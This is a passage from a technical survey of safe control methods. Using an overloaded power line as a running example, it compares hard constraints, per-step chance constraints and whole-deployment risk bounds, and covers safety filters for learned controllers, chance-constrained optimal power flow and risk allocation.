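Here ū is the planned input and K is a fixed gain. If the disturbances are bounded and K stabilises the system, the deviation x − x̄ stays within a bounded set. This set, placed around the nominal plan, is the tube. The designer tightens every limit by the width of the tube, so the true state stays within the original limits as long as the nominal state stays within the tightened ones.

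Faster correction of deviations allows a higher nominal flow on the line. Suppose the feedback rule removes half of any deviation in each step, while a new error of up to 20 MW arrives. The deviation can approach 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 MW, so the nominal flow has to stay at or below 60 MW. If the rule removes the whole deviation in one step, the deviation never exceeds 20 MW and the nominal flow can be as high as 80 MW.

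A control barrier function replaces the long plan with a test of the next step. It is a function b that is zero or positive on S and negative outside, such as 100 MW minus the flow. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues give, the controller may use only inputs for which

b(xₖ₊₁) − b(xₖ) ≥ −α(b(xₖ))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. The condition limits how much of the remaining margin one step can use up. Since α(r) is never larger than r, the margin cannot become negative, and the state stays in S by the same induction as before. With α(r) = r/2, a flow of 90 MW may rise to 95 MW at most in the next step. The robust version of the test has to hold even for an error of 20 MW, so it permits a planned flow of no more than 75 MW.

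The test takes little computation, but Schoellig and colleagues note that a suitable b is generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems and usually covers only part of the largest possible safe set.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates that largest set, at least approximately. It starts from the states that violate a limit and works backwards, adding every state from which the worst disturbances can force a violation whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the safe set. The calculation uses a grid over all the state variables, so the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the method is infeasible for systems with more than four state variables, which rules out all but the smallest models of a power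 network.

Set-based reachability works forwards, calculating a simple shape that encloses every state the system could reach at the next step and then checking whether the whole shape lies inside S. For most kinds of shape, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Because the shape may also include states the system cannot reach, the check sometimes rejects a safe input, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

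### Filters for learned controllers

These methods can also protect a system from a controller about which nobody can prove anything, such as a neural network. The network proposes an input, and a safety filter checks it before it reaches the system. A filter based on a barrier function solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to the barrier condition

The filter leaves acceptable proposals alone and changes the others as little as possible. If the network proposes a flow of 90 MW for the line when the highest safe flow is 80 MW, the filter sends the generators the 80 MW plan.

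A predictive safety filter does not need a large safe set in advance. At each step, it searches for a backup plan that starts with the proposed input, respects all the limits and ends in a small invariant set where a simple controller can take over. If no such plan exists, the filter makes the smallest change to the input that allows one. Krasowski and colleagues add that if the search fails at a later step, the system can follow the rest of the last backup plan until it reaches the small set or the search succeeds again. The filter takes more computation than a barrier function because it solves a planning problem over a whole horizon at every step.

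Filters make approval easier because their guarantee does not depend on the network. An operator can retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety proof, and an auditor can focus on the filter, its model and its disturbance set.

Krasowski and colleagues tested several filters on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor drone that moved only in a vertical plane. The quadrotor had six state variables. Random disturbances, each drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, pushed it sideways and vertically, and the researchers calculated a robust invariant set for exactly this range. They compared three ways of keeping the system inside this set: replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, projecting it onto the nearest safe one, and masking, which lets the learner choose only among safe actions. They combined these with five learning algorithms, trained each combination with ten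 random seeds, and evaluated the trained quadrotor controllers over 30 episodes.

With a filter, none of the quadrotor controllers violated a limit. Without one, three of the five algorithms (TD3, SAC and the continuous version of PPO) had mean violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96. DQN had a lower rate. The fifth, a version of PPO that chooses from a fixed list of actions, had no violations even without a filter, so filtering could only reduce its performance, and usually did. Its average reward was −0.11 without a filter and between −0.11 and −0.44 with one, depending on the type of filter and the training method.

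The filters also differed in how often they intervened. With SAC, projection changed about half of the actions, while replacement changed between 4% and 17%. In one configuration of continuous PPO, the filter replaced 86% of the actions. Such a system is safe, but the filter chooses most of the actions, so the operator gains little from training the network.

The simulation drew every disturbance from the set assumed in the filters' design. The zero violations therefore confirm that the proof and the software work together, but they provide no evidence about disturbances outside that set. The same work also surveys 47 publications on provably safe reinforcement learning. All six that concern power systems relied on simulators.

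### What the guarantee assumes

Brunke and colleagues remark that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formulation of the problem. For a hard constraint, the most important assumption is that every disturbance lies in W. If p is the probability that at least one disturbance in N steps falls outside W, the proof establishes only that

Pr(no violation in N steps) ≥ 1 − p

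The main objection to treating hard constraints as a separate class is that their guarantees depend on assumptions that may fail. If the line's forecast errors are Gaussian, there is about a 3% chance each year that at least one upward error exceeds the assumed maximum of 20 MW. In that case, the hard constraint is effectively a chance constraint, because it is guaranteed only with the probability that its assumption holds. The risk accumulates over the years, as it does under any per-step risk budget.

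Krasowski and colleagues accept that hard guarantees are generally not achievable under unbounded disturbances. They also point out that a hard guarantee is impossible to prove for filters that learn the system's behaviour as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a probability distribution over possible behaviours.

Even the 3% figure depends on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail. If the operator knows only the mean and standard deviation, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality allows errors above 20 MW in up to one step in 26, or about 4,000 times a year. An operator who uses a hard constraint still needs evidence about rare errors, which is difficult to collect.

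An error outside W can also make later errors inside W dangerous, because the proof covers only states in S and the first error can push the line out of S. Suppose an error of 25 MW raises the flow from a planned 80 MW to 105 MW. If the generators can lower the flow by at most 20 MW per step, the next plan can be no lower than 85 MW. Another error of 20 MW, which the design allows for, would then keep the line at 105 MW.

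Some disturbance sets follow from physics and do not depend on an estimated tail. A wind farm rated at 50 MW cannot produce more than that, so if the forecast is 35 MW, its output can exceed the forecast by at most 15 MW in any weather. This limits the upward error that a line carrying the power away must handle. The limit does not cover a broken sensor. Krasowski and colleagues require the measured state to be correct within known noise bounds, so the measuring equipment also needs verification.

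### When a disturbance falls outside the set

The assumption behind a hard constraint is explicit, so an operator can monitor it. Krasowski and colleagues describe a design by Fulton and Platzer in which one monitor checks which actions are safe under the model and another checks whether the system has behaved as the model predicts. On the line, the second monitor could count errors above 16 MW. Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 4 MW exceed this level about three times a year. If the errors are independent, three this large in one week would be a strong sign that the model is wrong and that 20 MW may not be a safe bound. The controller could then assume a larger set of possible errors and lower the planned flow before an overload happens.

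Monitoring works best when errors grow gradually. If a single 25 MW error follows an ordinary forecast, the monitor detects it only when the line is already overloaded.

The system can also have a fallback. Brüdigam (2022), in *Safety and Efficiency in Model Predictive Control for Systems with Uncertainty*, considers even a small permitted probability of violation unsuitable for safety-critical applications, but wants to avoid the caution of pure worst-case planning. He therefore combines two planners. A stochastic planner, which ignores unlikely disturbances, proposes the next input, and a safety planner overrides it if the input would lead to an unsafe state. According to Brüdigam, the combination usually behaves much like the stochastic planner alone, but remains safe when unlikely disturbances occur, as long as they stay within an assumed bound.

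This scheme saves capacity only if the safety planner has time to respond to an unlikely disturbance before it causes a violation. A car can often still brake after its controller misjudges another driver, but an error on the line takes effect within a single step. If the stochastic planner chose 87.6 MW, an error of 15 MW would overload the line before the safety planner could respond. The safety planner would have to reject the proposal and plan 80 MW, as it would have without the stochastic planner. The scheme might be more useful if the limit applied to the line's temperature, which takes minutes to rise.

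Brüdigam proposes a second method for cases where the assumptions about the constraints or the uncertainty bound fail. It chooses the input that minimises the probability of a violation. Suppose an unexpected event has left the flow on the line at 105 MW and the generators can lower it by 20 MW, so the best available plan is 85 MW. If the errors still have a standard deviation of 4 MW, the chance of an overload at the next step is about 0.009%. If a storm has raised the standard deviation to 10 MW, the chance is about 7%. The controller can no longer guarantee that the constraint will hold, but it still has a well-defined action. Brüdigam proves recursive feasibility for both methods and evaluates them in simulations, mainly of automated vehicles.

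Outsiders can also audit an explicit assumption. One error of 21 MW is enough to refute the claim that forecast errors never exceed 20 MW. A chance constraint is harder to refute, because even if a line meets an allowed overload probability of one in a million per step, it has about a one in ten chance of an overload in its first year. Auditors can also use conformance checking, which tests whether a model and its disturbance set account for all recorded behaviour of the real system. Passing this test does not establish how large the next error could be. Grid operators are used to explicit assumptions of this sort, because the N-1 criterion specifies a fixed list of events that the grid must withstand.

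### Feasibility and cost

Sometimes no input satisfies every hard constraint. If a town needs 85 MW over a line whose highest safe planned flow is 80 MW, the controller cannot both respect the limit and supply the whole town. Kushwaha and Biron list feasibility and deadlock among the open problems of filters based on barrier functions. In a deadlock, the system stays within its limits but makes no progress towards its goal. Krasowski and colleagues describe an overcautious automated car that stands at the side of the road for ever. The car is at least safe there, but a grid has no comparable resting state, because demand continues and cutting customers off is also harmful.

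Hard constraints can also become infeasible for minor reasons. In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, small numerical errors sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so the filter needed an earlier solution or a fail-safe controller as a backup. Repeated projection onto the edge of the safe set also left fewer safe actions for later steps. Schoellig and colleagues note that many designs use soft constraints because strict ones may be infeasible.

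How much capacity an operator gives up by using a hard constraint depends on the chance constraint it is compared with. The line's hard plan of 80 MW is well below what a chance constraint permits at ε = 0.1%, but only 1 MW below what one permits at ε = one in a million. With a single Gaussian error, most of the lost capacity comes from requiring a very small risk, and an operator who requires one gives up that capacity under either type of constraint.

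The comparison changes when the error has many sources. Suppose it comes from sixteen wind farms with independent forecast errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 MW and a maximum of 5 MW. The errors partly cancel, so their total still has a standard deviation of 4 MW, and the chance constraint with ε = 0.1% still permits about 87.6 MW. The hard constraint has to allow for all sixteen farms being wrong by 5 MW in the same direction, which requires a margin of 80 MW and reduces the plan to 20 MW.

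Designers can make hard constraints less conservative by making the disturbance set depend on the circumstances. If the total error never exceeds 12 MW in calm weather and 30 MW in storms, the line can carry a planned 88 MW on calm days and 70 MW on stormy ones, provided the controller detects a storm in time. Brüdigam uses hard constraints for the near part of a plan and chance constraints for the distant part, which the controller will revise before acting on it. This combination does not help on the line, where even the next step needs the full margin.

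The operator could instead limit the total error of the sixteen farms to 20 MW, which would restore the plan of 80 MW but make the disturbance set depend on a judgement about probability. The individual limits allow a total error of 80 MW, and the only reason to expect less is that the errors of sixteen independent farms are very unlikely to all be in the same direction at once.

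## The case for a per-step probability budget

The case for a per-step budget is that forecast errors rarely have a bound that is both certain and tight, so planning for the worst case wastes capacity. For the sixteen wind farms, a hard constraint permits a planned flow of 20 MW, while a chance constraint with ε = 0.1% permits 87.6 MW. In *Chance Constraints for Improving the Security of AC Optimal Power Flow*, Lubin, Dvorkin and Roald (2018) consider rigorous guarantees too conservative and too hard to obtain in practice, so they use an approximate method that aims for a stated violation probability.

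Proponents also point out that a controller that measures the flow and replans every five minutes can correct an overload at the next step. With Gaussian errors and ε = 0.1%, the average overload on the line is only 1.1 MW. If an overload of that size does no damage, there is little reason to give up a further 67.6 MW around the clock to prevent it.

Grid operators already use chance constraints to help decide how much reserve (spare generating capacity for correcting forecast errors) to hold, according to *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow*. Lubin and colleagues give Switzerland as an example.

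### Chance-constrained optimal power flow

Most of the research applies chance constraints to optimal power flow. Besides the cheapest generator outputs, the planner now has to consider how the generators will respond when the forecast is wrong. The usual model is automatic generation control (AGC), which keeps supply and demand in balance without human action. If wind and solar together produce Ω MW more than forecast, each generator i lowers its output by a fixed share of the surplus:

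actual output of generator i = pᵢ − βᵢΩ, where the shares βᵢ add up to 1

The planner chooses the outputs p, and often the shares β as well, to solve the following problem:

minimise the expected cost of generation, subject to

- planned supply = forecast demand
- Pr(generator i is within its limits) ≥ 1 − ε, for every generator
- Pr(the flow on line l is within its limit) ≥ 1 − ε, for every line

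Standard solvers need ordinary inequalities in place of the probabilities. In the simplified power-flow model that engineers call DC, each flow is a linear function of the outputs and the forecast errors. Gaussian errors therefore produce a Gaussian flow, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the margin formula from the single line applies to every flow limit F:

μ + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)σ ≤ F

Under the stated assumptions the conversion is exact, so a plan that just satisfies the inequality has a violation probability of exactly ε.

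In a network, the planner can also reduce σ by choosing which generators compensate for forecast errors. Suppose the line's σ of 4 MW comes from a single wind farm whose forecast error has a standard deviation of 10 MW. Each extra megawatt from the farm adds 0.6 MW to the line's flow, and the generator that compensates for it removes 0.2 MW, which leaves 0.4 MW. If a generator that removes 0.5 MW compensates instead, σ falls to 1 MW and the margin at ε = 5% shrinks from 6.6 to 1.6 MW. If the planner can choose the shares β, the inequality becomes a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle well even for large networks. Lubin and colleagues solved each version of a network with 118 nodes (the points where lines, generators and loads meet) in under four seconds.

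The tightened inequality can also be read as a hard constraint. *Chance Constraint Tuning* replaces Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) with a free parameter s, and the limit then holds for every error inside an ellipsoid whose size depends on s. On the line, a planner who accepts ε = 5% and one who insists on safety against all errors up to 6.6 MW would send the generators identical instructions. They disagree only about how to choose the 6.6 MW and what to say about larger errors.

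### Samples in place of a bell curve

The formula for the margin requires a known distribution. The scenario approach requires only samples from it, which could be past forecast errors. It takes N sampled errors, called scenarios, and looks for the cheapest plan that respects every limit in all of them. *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* uses a rule for how many scenarios are enough:

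N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + n)

Here n is the number of quantities the planner chooses, and δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample produces a plan that misses the target.

On the line, the planner chooses only the planned flow, so n = 1. With ε = 5% and δ = 0.01%, the rule requires 409 scenarios. The highest permitted plan is then 100 MW minus the largest of the 409 errors. For Gaussian errors, this is typically about 88 MW, compared with 93.4 MW from the exact formula. The scenario plan is lower because a new error exceeds the largest of 409 earlier ones only once in 410 steps on average, a violation probability of about 0.24% rather than the permitted 5%. The number of scenarios grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a budget of one in a million would require more than 20 million.

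The same excess caution appeared in tests on networks with 14, 57 and 118 nodes. *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* set a target of all limits holding together 95% of the time, but plans from the scenario approach typically achieved more than 99%. In 11 of 40 attempts the approach found no plan, although other samples showed that suitable plans existed. An alternative method, which smooths the probability and tunes the result to the 95% target, always found a plan, though one of its plans achieved only 92.1%. In the 14-node network, the scenario plans cost 17% more on average than the alternative's. In the 57-node network and the calmer of two 118-node cases, the difference was below 1%. Ignoring forecast errors was cheaper still, but in the 57-node network all limits held only 38% of the time under the resulting plan.

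Most scenarios do not affect the plan. On the line, any plan that meets ε = 5% leaves a margin of at least 6.6 MW, so 95% of the sampled errors could never cause an overload. Lukashevich, Gorchakov and colleagues (2021), in *Importance Sampling Approach to Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow*, exclude such scenarios and draw only from the tail, which they say makes real-time planning possible for networks with several hundred nodes. But to locate the tail, they assume Gaussian errors with known variances and correlations, which gives up the main advantage of sampling.

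*Chance Constraint Tuning* keeps the inequality μ + sσ ≤ F and finds s by trial and error. For the line at ε = 5%, the search would start between s = 0 and s = 4.36, the Chebyshev value, which suffices for any distribution. The midpoint, 2.18, leads to overloads in about 1.5% of Gaussian samples. This is too cautious, so the search moves down to 1.09, which gives too many overloads, at 13.8%. The third attempt, 1.63, gives 5.1% and is close to the exact answer of 1.645. The method works the same way when the distribution's shape is unknown, as long as there are enough samples.

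Its test network had 24 nodes and two uncertain power sources. Each search used 10,000 samples, took about ten rounds and ended with a check on 100,000 new samples. The target violation rate was 5% for each limit. In the new samples, the highest rate for any limit was 4.8% when the errors were Gaussian and 5.0% when they came from a non-Gaussian mixture of distributions.

These results are accurate, but the new samples came from the same distribution as the tuning samples. The other case studies also test their plans on new draws from the distribution the designer assumed. Such a test can expose a poor approximation, but not whether real forecast errors have heavier tails than the assumed ones.

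### What a smaller ε costs

Lubin and colleagues measured how the cost of generation changes with ε on the 118-node network, where eleven wind farms supplied about 28% of demand. They stressed the network by raising demand by 20% and lowering line limits by 20%. For each plan, they drew 1,000 sets of wind errors and recalculated the flows with the full nonlinear power-flow equations, because the planner had used a linear approximation.

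| Stated ε | Extra cost compared with ignoring the network effects of errors | Overloads on line 25 | Overloads on line 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 5.4% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | 11.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Reducing the allowed probability from 5% to 0.1% added little more than two percentage points to the cost, but the next tenfold reduction added more than seven. On the single line, that tenfold reduction needs only 2.5 MW of extra margin. The stressed network presumably has few cheap ways left to relieve its lines. This supports the proponents' claim that very small probabilities can be expensive, although the added cost depends heavily on how close the network already is to its limits.

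Line 25 behaved roughly as the planner intended. The 0.1% in the last row is a single overload in 1,000 samples, so it means little. Line 119 was overloaded in every sample at a stated ε of 0.5%. It connects to the reference node, where one generator makes up any remaining imbalance in the network. The linear approximation consistently underestimated that generator's output, and the additional power overloaded the line.

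Lubin and colleagues used what they call expert judgment to deal with this, lowering the limit on line 119 to 90% of its real value at a moderate extra cost. Line 119 was no longer overloaded in the results, but line 183, one line further from the reference node, was now overloaded in 37% of samples at ε = 5% and in 13% at ε = 1%. The researchers consider such cases unlikely in practice, where operators work with well-defined limits and can refine them.

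An engineer looking at the flows would notice a line that is always overloaded, but a controller relying on the same approximation would keep issuing plans with a calculated overload risk of 0.5%. Reducing ε does not reliably solve the problem. According to Lubin and colleagues, the mismatch is most noticeable at low values of ε, because a more cautious plan lies further from the operating point around which they linearised the equations. At ε = 0.01%, line 119 was still overloaded at about seventy times the stated rate.

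### Separate limits or one joint limit

A separate chance constraint for each component lets the planner control the risk to each line and generator. Lubin and colleagues prefer this for grid operation because it identifies the components or areas at high risk. Under a joint limit of 5%, a single line could account for all of the permitted risk, and the operator would see only that the network as a whole was within the limit.

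They also argue that separate limits keep the joint risk low in practice, because few constraints are active at once. Most lines carry so much less than their capacity that no plausible forecast error would overload them, so a hundred limits that each allow a 5% chance of violation do not make a violation somewhere nearly certain. Finally, joint limits are hard to enforce, and existing methods tend to be either very conservative or very slow.

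The 24-node network in *Chance Constraint Tuning* tests the argument about active constraints. In the run that the paper examines most closely, only three line limits and a group of generator limits were active. The generator limits were perfectly correlated because AGC moves all generators in proportion to the same total error. With 5% allowed per limit, at least one limit failed in about 16% of samples. The small number of active limits kept the joint risk far from 100%, but the risk was still three times the stated ε. When the search aimed for a joint risk of 5% instead, s rose from 1.67 to 2.21, and the cost of generation in this network rose by only 0.6%.

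*DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* argues the opposite. Separate limits give no strong guarantee for the system as a whole, and tightening them until they do can be needlessly expensive. The most popular way to tighten them is to apply Boole's inequality, usually by dividing ε equally among the limits. *Joint Chance Constraints in AC Optimal Power Flow* (Baker and Bernstein, 2018) gives the example of two neighbouring solar installations. When the voltage is too high at one, it is almost always too high at the other. Boole's inequality gives each installation only half of ε, even though each could have the full ε without raising the joint risk much.

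Their remedy first uses a classifier trained on past data to identify, from the current load and sunshine, which voltage limits could matter. For most of the day, none of the upper limits do. The method then estimates by sampling how often the remaining limits are violated together, and uses this overlap to loosen the individual limits.

Baker and Bernstein tested this on a local grid with 37 nodes, where solar panels could push up the voltage at eight of them. The joint limit on the probability of a violation was ε = 2%, and the plan was scored by a penalty for switching off solar power. Over three test days, planning without regard to uncertainty gave a penalty of 148.4 and a violation probability of up to 2.66%. Boole's inequality raised the penalty to 162.6 and lowered the highest violation probability to 1.85%. The new method met the limit, with a highest violation probability of 1.98%,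 and its penalty of 156.9 avoided 40% of the increase caused by Boole's inequality. The classifier wrongly dismissed 0.19% of the cases in which a voltage limit mattered, too few to break the joint limit in the simulation.

### A dispatch margin with operators behind it

In this literature, both separate and joint limits cover a single time step, but the risk accumulates over a year. *Unifying Chance-Constrained and Robust Optimal Power Flow for Resilient Network Operations* (Porras, Roald and colleagues, 2023) reports that work on chance-constrained power flow often sets ε between 0 and 10%. If the line ran at exactly ε = 5%, it would be overloaded at 5,256 steps a year. Even 0.01%, the bottom of Lubin and colleagues' range, would mean about ten overloads a year. That value of ε is roughly a thousand times the per-step budget that a yearly risk of 1% allows.

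None of these papers seems to offer ε as a condition for running a grid unattended. Lubin and colleagues present optimal power flow as one of the tools that support operators' decisions. If no plan satisfies the stated ε, they suggest raising it to obtain a feasible but less secure plan. That is sensible for an operator who has to dispatch something, but a deployment criterion would be of little use if the controller could relax it whenever it became hard to meet.

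Porras and colleagues treat ε as expressing the operator's attitude to risk. They write that the critical nature of power systems practically forces operators to guarantee robust feasibility, meaning that the system can be kept within its limits in every case. When AGC cannot cope, operators take over and set some generators by hand. A North American standard, BAL-005, requires manual control if AGC fails or threatens reliability. Roald, one of Porras's co-authors, also co-wrote the studies of separate limits, joint limits and tuning discussed above, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

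Proponents could reply that the number of overloads does not matter. At ε = 5%, the average overload on the line is 1.7 MW and may do no harm before the controller corrects it. But correcting it requires generators with spare capacity, and an ordinary chance constraint does not reserve any for the cases it does not cover.

Porras and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with three nodes, two generators, a demand of 80 MW and a wind farm with a forecast of 20 MW. The wind farm produces 20 MW more than forecast, 10 MW more or 20 MW less, with equal probability. With ε = 1/3, the cheapest plan costs €95 and does not cover the case in which the wind drops. Under this plan, one generator does all the balancing and the operator buys no upward reserve. If the wind drops, AGC pushes that generator above its maximum output and overloads a line, and the operator has no reserve to correct either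 problem. A plan under which AGC can handle all three cases costs €137.5.

Their own proposal costs €123 and includes 20 MW of upward reserve from the other generator, which the operator can call on manually if the wind drops. Here ε caps the probability that the operator has to step in, and the network's limits must hold in every scenario after any manual adjustments.

They then compared the three approaches on a 118-node network with 25 wind farms. Each plan was based on 1,000 scenarios and faced 100,000 new ones, and the results are averages over ten repetitions:

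| Requirement on the plan | AGC is sufficient | Manual adjustment also needed, and sufficient | Neither is sufficient | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGC copes with all 1,000 scenarios | 99.56% | 0.16% | 0.28% | €73,650 |
| Ordinary chance constraint, ε = 5% | 94.12% | 0.17% | 5.71% | €53,040 |
| Manual adjustment in at most 5% of scenarios | 94.30% | 5.41% | 0.29% | €60,150 |

The ordinary chance constraint was 28% cheaper than the plan that relied on AGC in every scenario, which is the saving its proponents promise. But when AGC failed under the chance constraint, manual adjustment rescued the system in only about 3% of cases, because the operator could draw only on reserve bought in advance. The test was deliberately difficult, since only six generators could provide reserve, but the result still contradicts the assumption that a controller can always correct an excursion by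 replanning. The plan in the first row is not a hard guarantee either, since it was safe in all 1,000 scenarios used to design it but failed in 0.28% of the new ones.

The combined approach relies on an operator to make manual adjustments. If each scenario stood for a five-minute step, the third plan would require these adjustments about 5,700 times a year, or sixteen times a day, and they would not be enough at roughly 300 further steps a year. To run such a system unattended, a designer would have to replace the manual adjustments with an automatic fallback. A budget of 5% could then be reasonable, because it would limit how often the controller uses the fallback. The fallback would have to keep the network within its limits, so it would need a much stricter guarantee of its own.

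## The case for a bound on the whole deployment

If a controller relies on a fallback, the fallback must be very unlikely to fail, and "very unlikely" is only definite over a stated period. Proponents of whole-deployment bounds want the deployment criterion to state that period, by limiting the probability of any violation over the controller's service life or, if no end is planned, the rate of violations per hour. Wang and Gros consider this kind of constraint arguably more meaningful than one on each step, because it directly limits the risk of running a mission. A regulator who accepts a 1% chance of an overload in a year can write that figure into the approval without knowing how often the controller acts.

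### The cost of equal division

The simplest way to enforce a yearly bound is to give every step an equal share of the risk. On the line, a yearly risk of 1% then requires a margin of about 20.8 MW, slightly more than the 20 MW that the hard constraint requires. Even with this larger margin, the operator cannot rule out an overload.

How much of the 20.8 MW margin is wasted depends on how the errors at different steps are related. Almost none is wasted if the error at each step is independent. If each error instead lasts a whole day and the controller does not correct for it, there are 365 independent errors a year, and a margin of 16.1 MW keeps the yearly risk at 1%. Dividing the risk equally among the 105,120 steps would still require 20.8 MW.

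*Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) describes the same waste in robot navigation, where overestimating risk can leave the planner with no feasible plan and the robot may freeze.

### Risk allocation

*Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) divides the total risk unequally among the steps of a plan. The method first gives each step an equal share and calculates a plan. It then takes part of the share from steps where the plan stays well clear of the limit and leaves its share unused, and gives it to steps where the limit restricts the plan. It replans and repeats, keeping the total risk the same.

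Unequal shares also help when capacity is worth more at some times than at others. For the line, the best division is the one where a small increase in risk would add the same value at every step. With Gaussian errors, v/φ(z) must then be equal at all steps, where v is the value of a megawatt, z is the margin in standard deviations and φ is the standard normal density. If a megawatt is worth ten times as much during 12,000 peak steps as during the other 93,120, the best division raises the peak plan from 79.2 to 80.4 MW and lowers the plan at other times to 78.6 MW. The peak steps make up 11% of the year and account for 58% of the risk.

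The gain is modest, and risk allocation does not recover the capacity lost to correlated errors. If the operator fixes the shares for the year and the controller keeps to them, the bound covers the closed loop. If an MPC controller instead chooses new shares for every plan, the bound covers only each individual plan.

### A memory of past violations

Dynamic programming could in principle find the best controller for the whole period without adding up separate risks. It starts at the last step and works backwards, calculating for every state the lowest expected cost of the remaining steps. This requires the total cost to be a sum over steps, but the probability of a completely safe year is not such a sum.

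Wang and Gros tried adding a penalty that depends on the probability of a safe mission. They found that the backward calculation works if the penalty is a linear function of that probability, and may work only then. A rule that accepts a 99.0% probability and rejects 98.9% is not linear. Their exact solution adds a function to the state, which makes the problem much harder to compute.

The memory variable that Cordiano and colleagues use, which records only whether a violation has already happened, is far simpler. With it, the designer can charge a penalty λ at the first violation and nothing for later ones, so the total cost is again a sum over steps. The calculation then has three parts:

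1. Choose a value of λ and find the policy with the lowest expected operating cost plus penalty.
2. Calculate the probability that this policy ever violates the constraint.
3. Raise λ if the probability is above ε, lower it if the probability is below, and repeat.

Cordiano and colleagues prove that their version of this procedure converges to a policy that is optimal and meets the limit. The penalty is calculated from ε, whereas in an ordinary soft constraint someone has to choose it. The resulting bound applies to the closed loop indefinitely.

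The proof assumes an exact solution, while the practical version approximates the expected costs with neural networks. Cordiano and colleagues tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to steer around a rectangular obstacle while random disturbances pushed it off course. They set a 10% limit on the probability of ever hitting the obstacle. Under the learned policy, the vehicle hit it in 4.5% of 200 30-step runs from one starting point. An MPC controller that planned against 25 sampled disturbance sequences hit it in 17% of runs, at a 27% higher cost. More samples would have made the MPC controller safer but slower, and it already needed 2.94 seconds per decision on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for the learned policy.

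Cordiano and colleagues then tried 185 starting points, with 500 runs from each. The learned policy met the 10% limit from 168 of them. From eleven others, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 10% to 20% of runs, though some of these results may be due to chance. From the remaining six, the collision rate was above 20% and as high as 71%. They suggest approximation errors or too little training data as possible causes. The proof does not cover the size of the approximation errors, so a regulator could not assume that the proven bound holds for this trained controller.

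### Replanning without losing the bound

Wang and Gros replan the rest of the mission at each step instead of calculating a policy for every state in advance. They track the remaining probability of safety, which is the probability, given the current state, that the rest of the mission will be free of violations.

If the operator keeps the original policy, the probability of staying safe for the rest of the deployment stays the same on average, counting runs with an earlier violation as zero, but it can fall in a particular run. Suppose the line starts the year with a 99% probability of staying safe. Nine winters in ten are mild and raise the probability for the rest of the year to 99.9%, while one in ten is stormy and lowers it to 90.9%. The average is still 99%, so the yearly bound holds, even though the operator faces about a 9% risk of a violation in a stormy winter.

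A controller that replans could break this balance. Suppose it relaxed its margins in every mild winter until the probability of meeting the constraint over the remaining time fell back to 99%, but could not raise that probability in stormy winters. The average yearly risk would then rise from 1% to 1.8%, even though the controller always planned for at least 99% when that was possible.

Wang and Gros prevent this with a condition on each new policy. Its remaining probability of safety must be at least γ times what the previous policy would achieve from the current state, where γ is at most 1. The previous policy always satisfies the condition, so the controller never runs out of valid plans. If the first policy is safe with probability S₀, the closed loop satisfies

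Pr(no violation in the whole mission) ≥ S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_{N−1}

Wang and Gros tested the scheme on a small linear system with Gaussian disturbances and a mission of 11 steps. With S₀ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99 at each of the ten updates, the formula guarantees safety in at least 88.63% of missions. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% were safe. They attribute the gap to the scenario method they used for planning, which requires many more samples than this problem needed.

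Eleven steps are very few compared with a year on the line, which has 105,119 updates. To go from 99.5% in the first plan to a guaranteed 99% over the year, the controller could give up only about five parts in a hundred million of its remaining probability of safety at each update. It would have to estimate that probability by simulation every five minutes, with a sampling error far larger than the allowance. Under the paper's rule, the number of scenarios also grows with the number of planned inputs. With one planned flow per step and a 1% risk, the rule requires about 21 million scenarios, each a full year of forecast errors. The proof shows that replanning is compatible with a whole-deployment bound, but an operator could not use this algorithm for a year of five-minute decisions.

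### Stochastic barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function can bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state without simulating the remaining mission. The bound that Laurenti and Lahijanian use for H steps is η + βH, where η bounds the function's starting value and β bounds its expected rise at each step. If β is zero, the probability is at most η however long the system runs.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, use this stronger version for reinforcement learning in an unknown environment. They train a model of the environment, a barrier function for that model and a control policy together. The bound covers the closed loop of the policy and the learned model. It applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate, so Wang and colleagues claim no deterministic guarantee. Their model must also be smooth, which excludes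 sudden changes such as a foot striking the ground.

If the line's errors follow the full bell curve, an overload is certain to happen eventually, so no barrier function with β = 0 and η < 1 exists for the line. The simplest barrier function equals 1 when the line is overloaded and 0 otherwise. It starts at 0 and its expected value rises by at most ε per step, so the bound after N steps is Nε, the same bound that Boole's inequality gives.

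Barrier functions are more useful for systems that drift towards a limit over many steps, although the guarantee they provide typically weakens linearly as the horizon lengthens, as Cordiano and colleagues note.

### Bounds on a single plan

Some methods treat the steps of a plan jointly but do not directly bound the risk of the whole deployment. The planner of de Groot and colleagues samples complete trajectories for all the pedestrians around a robot and looks for a path that avoids a collision in every sample. With enough samples, this limits the probability of a collision over the entire plan. They report faster trips than with planners that constrain each step or each pedestrian separately, with computation times of around ten milliseconds. But the guarantee covers only the planned trajectory, which the robot replaces long before completing it. The guarantee also depends on the model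 that predicts how people move.

*Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) goes further by connecting the plans. Its method records complete trajectories of prediction errors and fits a tube around most of them. It then tightens the limits by the width of the tube, as in ordinary tube-based MPC.

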